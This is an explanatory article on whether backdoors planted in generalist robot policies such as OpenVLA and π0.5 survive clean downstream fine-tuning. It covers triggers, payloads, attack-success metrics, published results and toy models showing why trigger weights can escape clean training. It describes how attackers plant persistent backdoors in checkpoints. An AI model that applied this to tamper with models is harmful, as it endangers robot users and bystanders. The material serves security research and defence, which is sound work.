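# Persistence of Backdoors in Generalist Robot Policies after Downstream Fine-Tuning

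## Robot policies, fine-tuning and planted triggers

A generalist robot policy is a large neural network, pretrained on recordings from many robots or tasks, that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training one from scratch is expensive. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that pretraining its open, 7-billion-parameter model took 14 days on 64 data-centre GPUs, while adapting the model to a new task takes 10 to 15 hours on one. So users typically start from published weights (the base checkpoint) and continue training on demonstrations from their own robot (downstream fine-tuning).

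Whoever controls a checkpoint before its release can train a backdoor into it, which is a hidden response to a trigger. The robot works normally until the trigger appears, such as a blue mug coming into view, and then it fails or makes a movement the attacker chose. A backdoor's persistence is how well it still works after the user fine-tunes the model on clean data, meaning demonstrations that contain neither the trigger nor malicious actions.

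Published tests of persistence disagree. *BadVLA* (2025), which presented the first backdoor attack designed for generalist robot policies, reported attack success rates averaging above 90% after retraining on new tasks. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported an average of 31.7% for the same attack after clean fine-tuning, compared with 95.3% for its own attack, INFUSE.

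### From camera frame to motor command

Most of the policies in these tests are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers make them by taking a vision-language model pretrained on internet images and text and training it further to output robot actions. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes the usual VLA as a vision-language backbone with an action head attached, and puts most backbones at 2 to 4 billion parameters. Some generalist policies don't start from a vision-language model. Octo, for example, has only 93 million parameters, and its developers designed it for robots from the outset. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes it as a general starting point for fine-tuning.

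In mathematical terms a VLA is a function f(x; θ). The input x combines an image with an instruction, θ stands for all the model's weights, and the output is an action. For a single arm the action is usually a list of seven numbers:

a = [ΔPx, ΔPy, ΔPz, ΔRx, ΔRy, ΔRz, G]

The first three give the distance the gripper should move along each axis, the next three its rotation, and G opens or closes it.

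OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, is a common target in backdoor studies and is convenient to follow from input to output. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes its architecture. In this example, the camera delivers one 224 by 224 pixel frame and the user has typed "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket".

The vision encoder first divides the frame into 256 patches and computes a feature vector for each. It contains two networks that run side by side. SigLIP provides features that reflect what things are, DINOv2 provides finer spatial detail, and the model joins the two vectors for each patch. A small three-layer network, the visual projector, then converts each patch vector into the format of a word embedding, the kind of vector a language model uses to represent a piece of text. A separate two-layer projector converts the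 joint readings (the angles of the arm's joints and the state of the gripper) into one additional embedding.

The image patches, joint readings and instruction now form a single sequence, which enters the language backbone, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The sequence also contains blank placeholders for the actions. In the single-arm tests, OpenVLA-OFT predicts eight time steps at once with seven numbers per step, so there are 56 placeholders. One pass through the backbone turns each placeholder into a vector that draws on everything else in the sequence. The action head, a four-layer network, maps these vectors to motor values. The robot carries out the eight steps, the camera takes a new frame, and the cycle repeats.

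The original OpenVLA predicts movements as language-model tokens instead of using a separate head of this sort. Its developers split the range of each action number into 256 bins and reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary to represent them. The model generates these tokens one at a time, as it would words, which is slow. Kim and colleagues measured about 4 actions a second, compared with 71 for OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera and joint readings added.

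The π models from the robotics company Physical Intelligence take a third approach, which *Pri4R* (2026) contrasts with OpenVLA-OFT. A dedicated transformer, called the action expert, reads the backbone's internal states and produces a sequence of actions by flow matching, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step. Information passes one way, from the image and language tokens to the action tokens.

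A backdoor has to connect a trigger in the image to the robot's movement, so its effect must pass through several of these parts. Users do not train all of them the same way.

### How users adapt a base checkpoint

VLAs perform poorly on robots and in settings that their pretraining did not cover, so publishers release base checkpoints meant to be fine-tuned. The π0.5 model card, Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, lists the model's intended use as a base for fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence likewise describes the older π0 base checkpoint as designed for fine-tuning, although it can run unmodified on tasks in its pretraining data.

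The user records demonstrations, often by steering the robot remotely, and trains the model to reproduce the recorded actions. In the OpenVLA-OFT recipe, training minimises the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated actions:

L(θ) = average of |f(x; θ) − a| over the user's demonstrations (x, a)

These fine-tuning datasets are small. OpenVLA was pretrained on 970,000 recorded episodes, then adapted with 10 to 150 demonstrations of a target task. Clean data contain no trigger, so L(θ) does not measure the model's response to one, and any effect of fine-tuning on a backdoor is a side effect of learning the user's task.

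Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. It needs the most memory, and many users choose something cheaper.

The best-known way to train fewer weights is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices beside them. A layer that multiplied its input by a weight matrix W now multiplies it by W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The dimension that B and A share is the rank. For a square layer 4,096 units wide, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while at rank 32 B and A together hold about 262,000. LoRA can still affect a backdoor even though W stays fixed, because BA can in principle cancel part of what W contributes.

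Users can also freeze whole parts of the model and train the rest. OpenVLA's developers compared several such choices on a real Franka arm, with 33 trials for each:

| What the user trains | Weights trained (millions) | Task success | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (full fine-tuning) | 7,188 | 69.7% ± 7.2 | 163 GB |
| Everything except the vision encoder | 6,760 | 47.0% ± 6.9 | 156 GB |
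| Vision encoder, token embeddings and last layer | 914 | 62.1% ± 7.9 | 64 GB |
| Last layer and token embeddings | 465 | 30.3% ± 6.1 | 51 GB |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 98 | 68.2% ± 7.5 | 60 GB |

The standard errors are too wide to distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning. Freezing the vision encoder lowered performance by about 23 points, and the developers concluded that the visual features have to adapt to the new scene. This gives users a practical reason to train the vision encoder, whatever they do with the rest of the model.

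Fine-tuning practice differs from model to model. NVIDIA's *Policy Post-Training (GR00T N1.7)* gives an example command for fine-tuning the company's 3-billion-parameter robot model on a new embodiment (the particular robot body, with its cameras and action format). The command freezes the language model and trains the vision encoder, the projector and the action-generating part. A user who runs it therefore deploys the same language-model weights they downloaded. Any change an attacker had made to those weights would still be there, although the model might no longer behave the same way once the parts around them had been trained.

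Moving to a different robot can require a bigger change. Kim and colleagues adapted OpenVLA to ALOHA, a platform with two arms, three cameras and 14 joint readings. The base model's pretraining had covered only single arms, with one camera and no joint readings, and its outputs were relative movements of one gripper. ALOHA takes target angles for the joints of both arms. The old output layer was unusable here, so they put in a new action head, which had to learn its mapping from the user's demonstrations alone. For the shorts-folding task, they had 20 demonstrations and held one back for validation.

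Replacing the output head removes anything an attacker had stored in it, but the encoder, projector and backbone remain. When Kim and colleagues skipped OpenVLA's robot pretraining and applied the same fine-tuning recipe directly to the underlying vision-language model, average success on simulated tasks fell by 5.2 percentage points. Useful knowledge from the base checkpoint therefore survives even a substantially different kind of fine-tuning. Users depend on this knowledge, but a backdoor in the remaining components might survive too.

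### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor has a trigger, which is the input that activates it, and a payload, which is what the robot then does. *BadVLA* tested three triggers: a block of pixels pasted into the image, a red mug and a red stick. Everyday objects are more worrying triggers because an attacker can place one in a room without accessing the robot's software, and a bystander might do so by accident.

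Payloads range from plain failure to a specific movement. The *BadVLA* payload makes the arm fail at its task. The arm starts normally, but errors build up from one step to the next, so it drifts from its path and misses the object. The payload in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) instead redirects the arm along a different trajectory while the instruction stays the same. Unlike an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern that confuses an unmodified model by exploiting weaknesses left by ordinary training, a backdoor exists because somebody altered the weights.

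Whether persistence matters depends on the attacker's access. Zhou and colleagues consider an attacker who has full control of the base model until its release, but afterwards cannot see users' demonstrations, influence their training or edit the model. The attacker must therefore plant the backdoor before users begin fine-tuning, which may erase it.

An attacker might instead add poisoned demonstrations to the user's fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then teaches the backdoor, and the user deploys the resulting policy with no further training. Persistence matters only if the user later trains on clean data to repair the policy. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* tests this on OpenVLA-OFT, after an attack that poisoned 1% of the training data. Another 5,000 steps of clean training lowered the attack's success, by the study's own measure, from 86.4% to 73.4%. Normal task success also fell, from 95.2%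 to 90.2%, so some of the drop in attack success probably reflects a less capable policy rather than a weaker backdoor.

*BadVLA* considers another setting, in which a customer pays an outside company to train a model. The company can tamper with the training samples, the loss function or the optimisation, but cannot influence deployment. If the customer uses the returned model unchanged, the backdoor does not have to survive any further training. A customer who fine-tunes the model is in the same position as someone who downloaded a tampered checkpoint.

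Zhou and colleagues set three conditions for the tampered checkpoint. Let θ₀ be the weights of the clean base model, θ† the weights after tampering, and θᵤ the weights after a user fine-tunes θ† on clean data. Let x be an ordinary input, x′ an input containing the trigger, and y† the malicious action.

- Normal behaviour on clean inputs: f(x; θ†) ≈ f(x; θ₀).
- Malicious behaviour on triggered inputs: f(x′; θ†) = y†.
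- Survival of clean fine-tuning: f(x′; θᵤ) = y†, although the user's data contain no poisoned example.

The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden, because a user who tests the downloaded policy on ordinary tasks finds nothing wrong. It also has to hold after fine-tuning, since users won't keep a robot that fails at its job. An attacker can check the first two conditions before release. The third depends on data, training methods and perhaps a robot that the attacker has never seen, so the attacker has to choose a θ† for which it holds across a range of possible θᵤ. The equals signs are an idealisation, because a robot arm never repeats a movement exactly, so the experiments count completed and failed tasks.

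### LIBERO and SimplerEnv

Most of that counting takes place in simulation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *LIBERO*, a benchmark of 130 manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. They wanted to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, so they sorted the tasks by what changes between them. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but must pick the right one of two identical bowls by its location. In LIBERO-Object, the object to pick up changes from task to task. In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and layout stay the same and the goal changes. Each of these suites has ten tasks.

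The remaining 100 tasks mix all these kinds of change. Liu and colleagues split them into LIBERO-90, with 90 short tasks intended for pretraining, and LIBERO-Long (often called LIBERO-10), with ten longer tasks for testing afterwards. This split suits research on persistence. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, planted their backdoor during training on LIBERO-90, then fine-tuned on clean data from the ten-task suites, as a user would.

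SimplerEnv runs policies trained on real-world data in simulated copies of two common robot set-ups, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced it as SIMPLER in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. Across roughly 1,500 episodes, success in simulation correlated strongly with success on the physical robots. They designed it to rank policies in the right order rather than reproduce each policy's real success rate. They validated it on policies performing normal tasks, which doesn't show how faithfully it would reproduce the effect of a physical trigger. *BadVLA* used the Google Robot tasks and Zhou and colleagues used the WidowX tasks, so their SimplerEnv results come from different robots.

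### The attack success rate

*BadVLA* scored its backdoors with a formula that Zhou and colleagues adopted. It needs four task success rates. Write A for the attacked model and C for a clean model that never had a backdoor, with the subscript t for trials with the trigger present and 0 for trials without it. The attack success rate (ASR) is then

ASR = min(1, (1 − Aₜ/Cₜ) × (A₀/C₀)) × 100%

The first factor measures how much of the model's normal success is lost when the trigger is present. It compares the attacked model with a clean model facing the same trigger, because an unfamiliar object on the table can lower any robot's performance. In one *BadVLA* test, adding a mug to the scene lowered the clean model's success rate from 98.3% to 95.0%, so a similar drop in the attacked model should not be counted as an effect of the backdoor.

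The second factor lowers the score of an attack that damages the model even without the trigger. Two simpler poisoning methods in *BadVLA* produced models that failed every task, with or without the trigger. The first factor alone would give these methods an ASR of 100%, but multiplying by A₀/C₀, which is zero here, reduces it to zero. The cap at 1 applies when the attacked model happens to do slightly better than the clean one on ordinary trials.

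Zhou and colleagues tested INFUSE on LIBERO-Spatial, using OpenVLA after clean fine-tuning. With the trigger present, the attacked model completed 2.0% of its tasks, compared with 96.2% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the attacked model completed 95.6% and the clean model 96.9%.

1 − 2.0/96.2 = 0.979

95.6/96.9 = 0.987

0.979 × 0.987 = 0.966, an ASR of 96.6%

The figure is 3.4 points below 100% almost entirely because the robot still completed a few tasks with the trigger in view and became slightly less skilled without it. The calculation uses the fine-tuned model, so 96.6% measures the backdoor's persistence. The trigger still made the robot fail nearly every time, but the figure does not indicate what the robot did instead of its task.

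## The view that clean fine-tuning removes most backdoors

Zhou and colleagues argue that users unknowingly erase most earlier backdoors when they fine-tune robot policies. In their tests, fine-tuning OpenVLA-7B on clean demonstrations left three earlier attacks with average success rates of 7.8%, 27.4% and 31.7%. They present INFUSE as an exception because they designed it to survive this kind of training. There are good reasons to expect most backdoors to fade, since neural networks lose old behaviour when they learn something new, and a malicious robot movement can go wrong at many points over the hundreds of control steps it requires.

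### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a network's performance on earlier tasks after it trains on later ones. It happens because the tasks share weights, and ordinary training changes those weights to reduce the error on the current data without preserving the values that earlier tasks depend on.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measured forgetting in π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 by training them on the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite one after another. On LIBERO-Object, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points for π0 and 75 for GR00T when the models learned later tasks without experience replay, which mixes stored samples from old tasks into the new data. With replay, the loss was close to zero, so the resistance in the title depends on it. A user who fine-tunes a backdoored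 checkpoint has no triggered demonstrations to replay, so the backdoor does not get this protection.

How much a model forgets also depends on the type of training. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when VLAs learned successive tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, but catastrophic forgetting when they learned by supervised fine-tuning. Supervised training makes the demonstrated actions more likely even if the model previously assigned them a very low probability, which can require large changes to the weights. Robot users typically use supervised fine-tuning.

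*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) gives an extreme example. Fine-tuning the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on robot data alone reduced its POPE score from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in an image. Random yes-or-no answers would score around 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

Whether a backdoor suffers the same fate depends on how its weights overlap with those of the user's task. Let g_c be the gradient of the error on clean demonstrations and gₜ the gradient on triggered ones. A clean training step of size η changes the error on the triggered demonstrations by roughly

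ΔLₜ ≈ −η ⟨g_c, gₜ⟩

When the inner product ⟨g_c, gₜ⟩ is negative, the two gradients conflict, and a clean training step weakens the backdoor by raising the error on triggered demonstrations. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* found such a conflict in 68% of its measurements on OpenVLA-OFT when clean and triggered data trained the same LoRA matrices. Unrelated gradients would conflict about half the time, and the average cosine similarity was only −0.10, so clean training pushed against the backdoor only weakly. The measurements were also taken while the model was learning both behaviours at once, not during a user's later fine-tuning.

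Forgetting is limited evidence that fine-tuning removes backdoors. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA can avoid the large loss of earlier abilities that often follows full fine-tuning. Users who choose LoRA may therefore also preserve more of a backdoor. A skill that no longer works may also still be in the weights. In the LIBERO experiments on forgetting, π0 regained its best performance on a "forgotten" task in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps. On three of the four suites, a small policy without pretraining needed more steps to relearn a task than it had needed to learn it originally.

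Those experiments also suggest why a skill can fail without disappearing. Combining the newer backbone with the older action head hurt performance more than the reverse combination did, apparently because the old action head could no longer correctly use the features the changed backbone produced. A backdoor could stop working for the same reason while much of it remained in the model.

### Malicious movements that must last

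Zhou and colleagues add a reason specific to robots. A policy observes the scene repeatedly as it works, and they argue that this feedback can dilute or cancel a trigger's effect.

In the π0 and π0.5 tests in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, an episode could run for up to 220 control steps on LIBERO-Spatial and 520 on LIBERO-Long. The policies made a new prediction after every five actions, or up to 44 predictions per episode on the shorter suite. Suppose a backdoor produces the right malicious actions in 98% of its predictions, and a single miss ruins the movement. Over 44 predictions, it would complete the movement in 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41%, of episodes. Small errors therefore add up, although this calculation is too pessimistic for the attacker because real robots can recover from some misses.

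The same study found this pattern in weak backdoors. OpenVLA-OFT was trained with two earlier attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA-VT, which are meant to make the robot put a cup on a plate instead of following its instruction. Only 1% of the training data contained the attack. When the cup was present, the arm nearly always moved towards it, but GoBA's completion rate dropped by about 50 percentage points between lifting the cup and releasing it, and BackdoorVLA-VT's dropped by 45 points between release and stable placement. The robot completed the malicious task in 7.6% of episodes with GoBA and 14.8% with BackdoorVLA-VT.

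However, it also failed its original task in 93.6% and 87.4% of those episodes, so a backdoor too weak to finish a chosen movement could still prevent the robot from doing its task. This considerably weakens the argument from long episodes when the attacker only wants the robot to fail, as in *BadVLA*, because a short disturbance may be enough.

Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, found a similar split in world models, which are learned simulators that a controller uses to predict the results of its actions. Attempts to repair a backdoored world model weakened the attacker's control over which action the controller chose, but the trigger still made the controller fail. Moderate clean fine-tuning could leave that failure intact, and more aggressive training could remove it only after normal control had become substantially worse. Their experiments used small simulated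 control tasks and did not test VLAs.

### Attack success after clean fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that clean fine-tuning removes backdoors. They tested the three earlier attacks in the same way as INFUSE, with clean fine-tuning on each of four LIBERO suites.

The simplest attack follows BadNet, a classic method for image classifiers, and pairs a fixed patch in the camera image with a malicious action. Adversarial-VLA borrows from work on adversarial patches. It trains the model to move each number in the robot's action towards whichever end of the range is farther from the correct value. BadVLA instead changes the vision part of the model so that the trigger produces abnormal internal features, without teaching a specific malicious action.

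The table gives each model's task success after clean fine-tuning, first without the trigger and then with it, and the ASR in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Suite | No backdoor | BadNet-style | Adversarial-VLA | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.9 → 96.2 | 92.5 → 91.0 (5.2) | 94.7 → 70.5 (26.1) | 92.4 → 54.0 (41.8) |
| Object | 98.1 → 96.6 | 97.2 → 92.4 (4.3) | 98.5 → 62.5 (35.4) | 95.5 → 60.6 (36.3) |
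| Goal | 95.5 → 95.5 | 91.5 → 78.5 (17.1) | 90.6 → 76.4 (19.0) | 75.5 → 67.8 (22.9) |
| LIBERO-10 | 95.1 → 93.2 | 90.5 → 88.6 (4.7) | 89.2 → 64.5 (28.9) | 85.0 → 66.4 (25.9) |
| Average ASR | – | 7.8 | 27.4 | 31.7 |

Clean fine-tuning can fairly be said to remove the BadNet-style backdoor on three of the four suites. On LIBERO-Spatial, for example, the trigger lowered success by 1.5 points, compared with 0.7 for a model that never had a backdoor. The exception is LIBERO-Goal, where the trigger lowered success by 13 points.

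The BadVLA backdoor is harder to describe as mostly removed. On LIBERO-Spatial, the fine-tuned model completed 92.4% of its tasks without the trigger, so a user would notice nothing wrong in ordinary use, but it completed only 54.0% when the trigger appeared.

Fine-tuning still made a large difference. In the original *BadVLA* tests, before any fine-tuning on clean data, a model with a block of pixels as its trigger completed 95.0% of LIBERO-10 tasks without the trigger and none with it. The fine-tuned model tested by Zhou and colleagues completed 66.4% of LIBERO-10 tasks with the trigger present. The two groups trained their models separately, so the comparison is approximate.

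The ASR also makes the remaining BadVLA backdoor look somewhat stronger than it was, because the formula counts some general loss of skill as attack success. On LIBERO-Goal, BadVLA had an ASR of 22.9%, but the trigger lowered its success rate by only 7.7 points. Without the trigger, the model was already 20 points below the clean one. Averaged over the four suites, the trigger lowered success by almost the same amount for BadVLA (24.9 points) and Adversarial-VLA (24.8 points). Another backdoored model that Zhou and colleagues tested had an ASR of 15.3% even though its success rate rose slightly with the trigger, from 76.0% to 77.5%. A model can therefore have a low ASR even when the trigger has no effect, which favours the view that fine-tuning removes most backdoors.

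Zhou and colleagues tested BadVLA on other models and on a real robot as well, again after clean fine-tuning:

| Model and test | Average ASR | Lowest and highest ASR on a suite or task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, LIBERO | 31.7% | 22.9% and 41.8% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 45.2% | 29.1% and 72.5% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 39.4% | 29.2% and 56.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 36.6% | 25.0% and 57.7% |

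The abstract's figure of 38.8% for BadVLA in simulation is the mean of the three simulation averages, (31.7 + 45.2 + 39.4) / 3, and excludes the Franka arm.

In one case, which is not visible in the averages, the backdoor clearly survived. On LIBERO-Goal, the π0.5 model's success rate fell from 89.8% to 20.4% when the trigger appeared. BadVLA's ASR on OpenVLA-7B was lowest on this same suite, so a user could not have predicted the danger from tests on that model.

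The Franka results are less clear because even the model without a backdoor succeeded in only 29.3% of trials on average. The BadVLA model succeeded in 28.0% without the trigger and 19.0% with it. SpatialVLA had a similar problem on three of its four tasks, where the clean model succeeded less than 30% of the time. On the fourth, putting an eggplant in a basket, the clean model always succeeded, and the trigger reduced the BadVLA model's success rate from 100% to 44%.

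### How far to trust the case for removal

Zhou and colleagues had a reason to want these low numbers, since INFUSE looks better when competing attacks do poorly. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Zhou and colleagues trained the competing models themselves, and choices in planting a backdoor can affect how long it lasts. Implementation does matter, because the simple poisoning attacks in *BadVLA* produced models that failed every task, while similar attacks by Zhou and colleagues produced capable robots. BadVLA's developers also reported much higher persistence for their own attack. In February 2026 the INFUSE project page still listed the code as "Coming Soon", so other groups could not use it to check the comparison.

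Some independent evidence also supports this view. Cui, Han and colleagues note in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks Under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that backdoors planted in language models without special precautions weaken after later updates. But some backdoors survived when *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers on small clean datasets for 20 rounds. On one dataset, the attack still worked more than 99% of the time in two of the three network designs. On another, its success rate fell to 3.1% in one design but stayed above 60% in the other two. Accuracy on normal images recovered quickly in some models whose backdoor survived, so high accuracy did not show that the backdoor was gone.

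Longer clean training may not remove the backdoor either. In the repair test in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, the first 1,000 steps of clean training lowered the rate at which the robot completed the malicious task by 9 percentage points, to 77.4%. The next 4,000 steps lowered it by only 4 more. This may be because the policy already performed well on the clean task, leaving little error to drive further changes to the weights.

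The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Zhou and colleagues make. Clean fine-tuning usually weakens backdoors that were not designed to survive it, and it can almost eliminate the simplest ones. Calling the rest "erased" sets a low standard for security. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that a language-model backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after unrelated fine-tuning, and described this as a serious supply-chain risk. BadVLA's success rates after fine-tuning are close to that figure, although the two studies measure success differently.

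A trigger can also stay in place for many tasks. If someone leaves the trigger object on the workbench for ten attempts, and the attempts are independent, the BadVLA model that completed 54.0% of LIBERO-Spatial tasks with the trigger in view has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.54¹⁰) of failing at least once. The chance is about 32% for the model without a backdoor.

Most of these failures would probably be harmless, such as a bowl left in the wrong place, but the ASR counts them the same as dangerous ones. How dangerous a failure is depends on the robot's job. *TMT* (2026), which presents a detector for backdoors in robot policies, gives the example of a robot that suddenly drops a knife. A backdoor that still caused this a third of the time would be a serious hazard to anyone nearby.

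## The view that backdoors survive because clean data never exercise them

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if that weight affects the model's error on the training data. If part of a network responds only to the trigger, clean demonstrations never activate it, so training leaves it unchanged. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), an early study of defences for image and speech classifiers, used this argument to explain why some backdoors outlasted retraining. The main evidence that this can happen in a VLA comes from *BadVLA*, whose backdoor still made the robot fail after retraining on new tasks.

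### A model with one trigger feature

The argument is easiest to follow in a model with two inputs and two weights:

output = w·x + v·t

Suppose one number in the robot's action is wx + vt, where x is an ordinary visual feature, such as the position of a bowl, and t measures how strongly the trigger appears. The weight w encodes the normal skill, and v encodes the backdoor. The attacker publishes a model with w = 1 and v = 1. When x = 0.5 and there is no trigger (t = 0), the output is 0.5, the correct movement. With the trigger in full view (t = 1), the output is 1.5, and the arm moves three times as far as it should.

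A user now fine-tunes the model on demonstrations with correct actions a. If training minimises half the squared error, the gradients for one demonstration are

gradient on w = (w·x + v·t − a)·x

gradient on v = (w·x + v·t − a)·t

On clean data t = 0, so the gradient on v is zero however large the error is. Suppose the new task needs movements twice as large, so that a = 2x. Training moves w from 1 to 2 and leaves v at 1, so the robot learns the new task but the trigger still adds 1 to the output. More clean demonstrations or training steps would not change v. The same holds for the absolute error that OpenVLA-OFT minimises, because t multiplies that gradient too.

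*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves a general version of this view for linear models with many features. During fine-tuning, gradient descent never changes how the feature extractor responds to a direction perpendicular to every training input. The paper is about why fine-tuned models do badly on unfamiliar inputs and does not discuss backdoors, but a trigger absent from the user's data could be one of these directions. Small datasets, such as those robot users typically collect, leave more such directions unchanged.

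### When the trigger feature is slightly active

It is unlikely that any feature in a real network responds to the trigger and to nothing else. If the trigger is a red mug, a red bowl may produce a weak response as well. To model this, let t be +0.1 or −0.1 equally often on clean data, independently of x, and let w already be correct for the user's task. The error on each demonstration is then v·t, and the gradient on v is v·t². With a learning rate η, each training step multiplies v by the same factor, so after n steps

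v = v₀ (1 − η·t²)ⁿ

The table gives the value of v for a starting value of 1 and η = 0.1.

| Size of t on clean data | v after 1,000 steps | v after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| 0.03 | 0.914 | 0.407 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | below 0.001 |

Because the decay rate scales with t², a response one tenth as strong makes the decay about a hundred times slower. A trigger feature that barely responds to clean data can therefore survive long fine-tuning, while one that responds modestly to ordinary scenes disappears.

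The decay also depends on t varying independently of x. If every clean demonstration instead has x = 1, t = 0.1 and a = 1, the backdoored model starts with an output of 1.1, and lowering either weight can correct it. Because x is ten times t, training lowers w ten times as much as v. Training stops at about w = 0.901 and v = 0.990, where the error is zero and the backdoor has lost 1% of its strength. Clean data can thus activate the trigger feature in every frame and still barely weaken the backdoor.

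The gradient on v also contains the error, so v changes slowly when the model already does well on the user's data. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) gives this as the basic reason fine-tuning is a poor defence for classifiers, especially when the clean dataset is less than 10% of the size of the original training data. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests the same cause. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that even fine-tuning on all the available clean samples often left models in a "backdoor region" where the backdoor still worked.

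This protection should be weaker for robots. Those studies retrained classifiers that already performed well on the task, whereas users usually fine-tune a robot policy to teach it something new. The policy's errors are therefore large at the start of training, which leads to large changes in any weight involved in processing clean inputs.

### Other ways to lose the backdoor

Weight decay shrinks weights whether or not the data exercise them. *Pick your Poison* (2023) includes fine-tuning with weight decay among the backdoor defences it surveys. In its simplest form, weight decay multiplies every trained weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. For η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, 10,000 steps would lower v by only 1%, so mild weight decay does little to weaken a backdoor. With LoRA, decay normally applies only to the small added matrices and doesn't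 shrink the original weights, so the added matrices have to counteract the backdoor. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), this requires an update large enough relative to the pretrained weights and aligned much more closely with the clean task than with the trigger.

Backdoors can share neurons with normal behaviour, which is a bigger problem for the zero-gradient argument. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020), changing the training settings of a standard backdoored classifier produced backdoor neurons that clean inputs also activated. Clean training can change the weights of such neurons.

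*Fine-Pruning* allows a rough test of how much this matters. It compared models with ordinary backdoors to models whose backdoors were deliberately confined to neurons that clean inputs use, and fine-tuned both on clean data. The figures are attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Classifier | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor in shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
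| Speech recognition | 77.0% → 43.5% | 78.0% → 52.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

The traffic-sign results fit the argument well, since fine-tuning barely weakened the ordinary backdoor but cut the success of the one in shared neurons by more than half. The speech results weigh slightly against it. In face recognition, fine-tuning erased an ordinary backdoor, although accuracy on clean images stayed at 97.8%. Inactive neurons therefore cannot fully explain what happens to a backdoor during fine-tuning, even in the small networks for which *Fine-Pruning* proposed the idea.

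Clean data can also contradict a backdoor by teaching the correct answer for similar inputs. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) retrained the connector between the audio and language parts of a speech model on clean data. This erased backdoors that affected transcription and the recognition of gender and age, but only weakened one that affected emotion recognition. The paper tentatively suggests that a backdoor lasts longer when its false answer is plausible for the input, as "angry" might be for a frightened voice.

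Finally, later layers can change while the trigger weight stays the same. Add a later weight h to the small model:

output = h·(w·x + v·t)

The trigger now contributes h·v·t. If fine-tuning halves h and doubles w, the robot's normal behaviour is unchanged but the backdoor's effect is halved. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes how a backdoor can weaken this way in language models. Trigger words are rare in ordinary text, so the weights tied to them may not change, but changes to the connections inside the model can still erase the backdoor's effect.

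### Measured overlap between clean and triggered training

In the notation used earlier for forgetting, the zero-gradient argument is that ⟨g_c, gₜ⟩ = 0, so a clean training step would have no first-order effect on the backdoor. In research on classifiers, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* that the gradients of clean and backdoor tasks tend to be perpendicular. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) build on this finding in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, but note that in practice the gradients are not always strictly perpendicular and overlap substantially for some attacks.

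The amount of overlap matters because forgetting grows as two tasks become more aligned, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) showed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that complete removal needs training that pushes directly against the backdoor and stays perpendicular to the clean task, which ordinary fine-tuning does not aim to do. They also show that much of a backdoor can remain after a deliberate attempt to remove it. Several defences reduced attack success to low levels in image classifiers, but a few rounds of training on data with a small number of poisoned samples brought it back above 80% in most cases. Models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same training.

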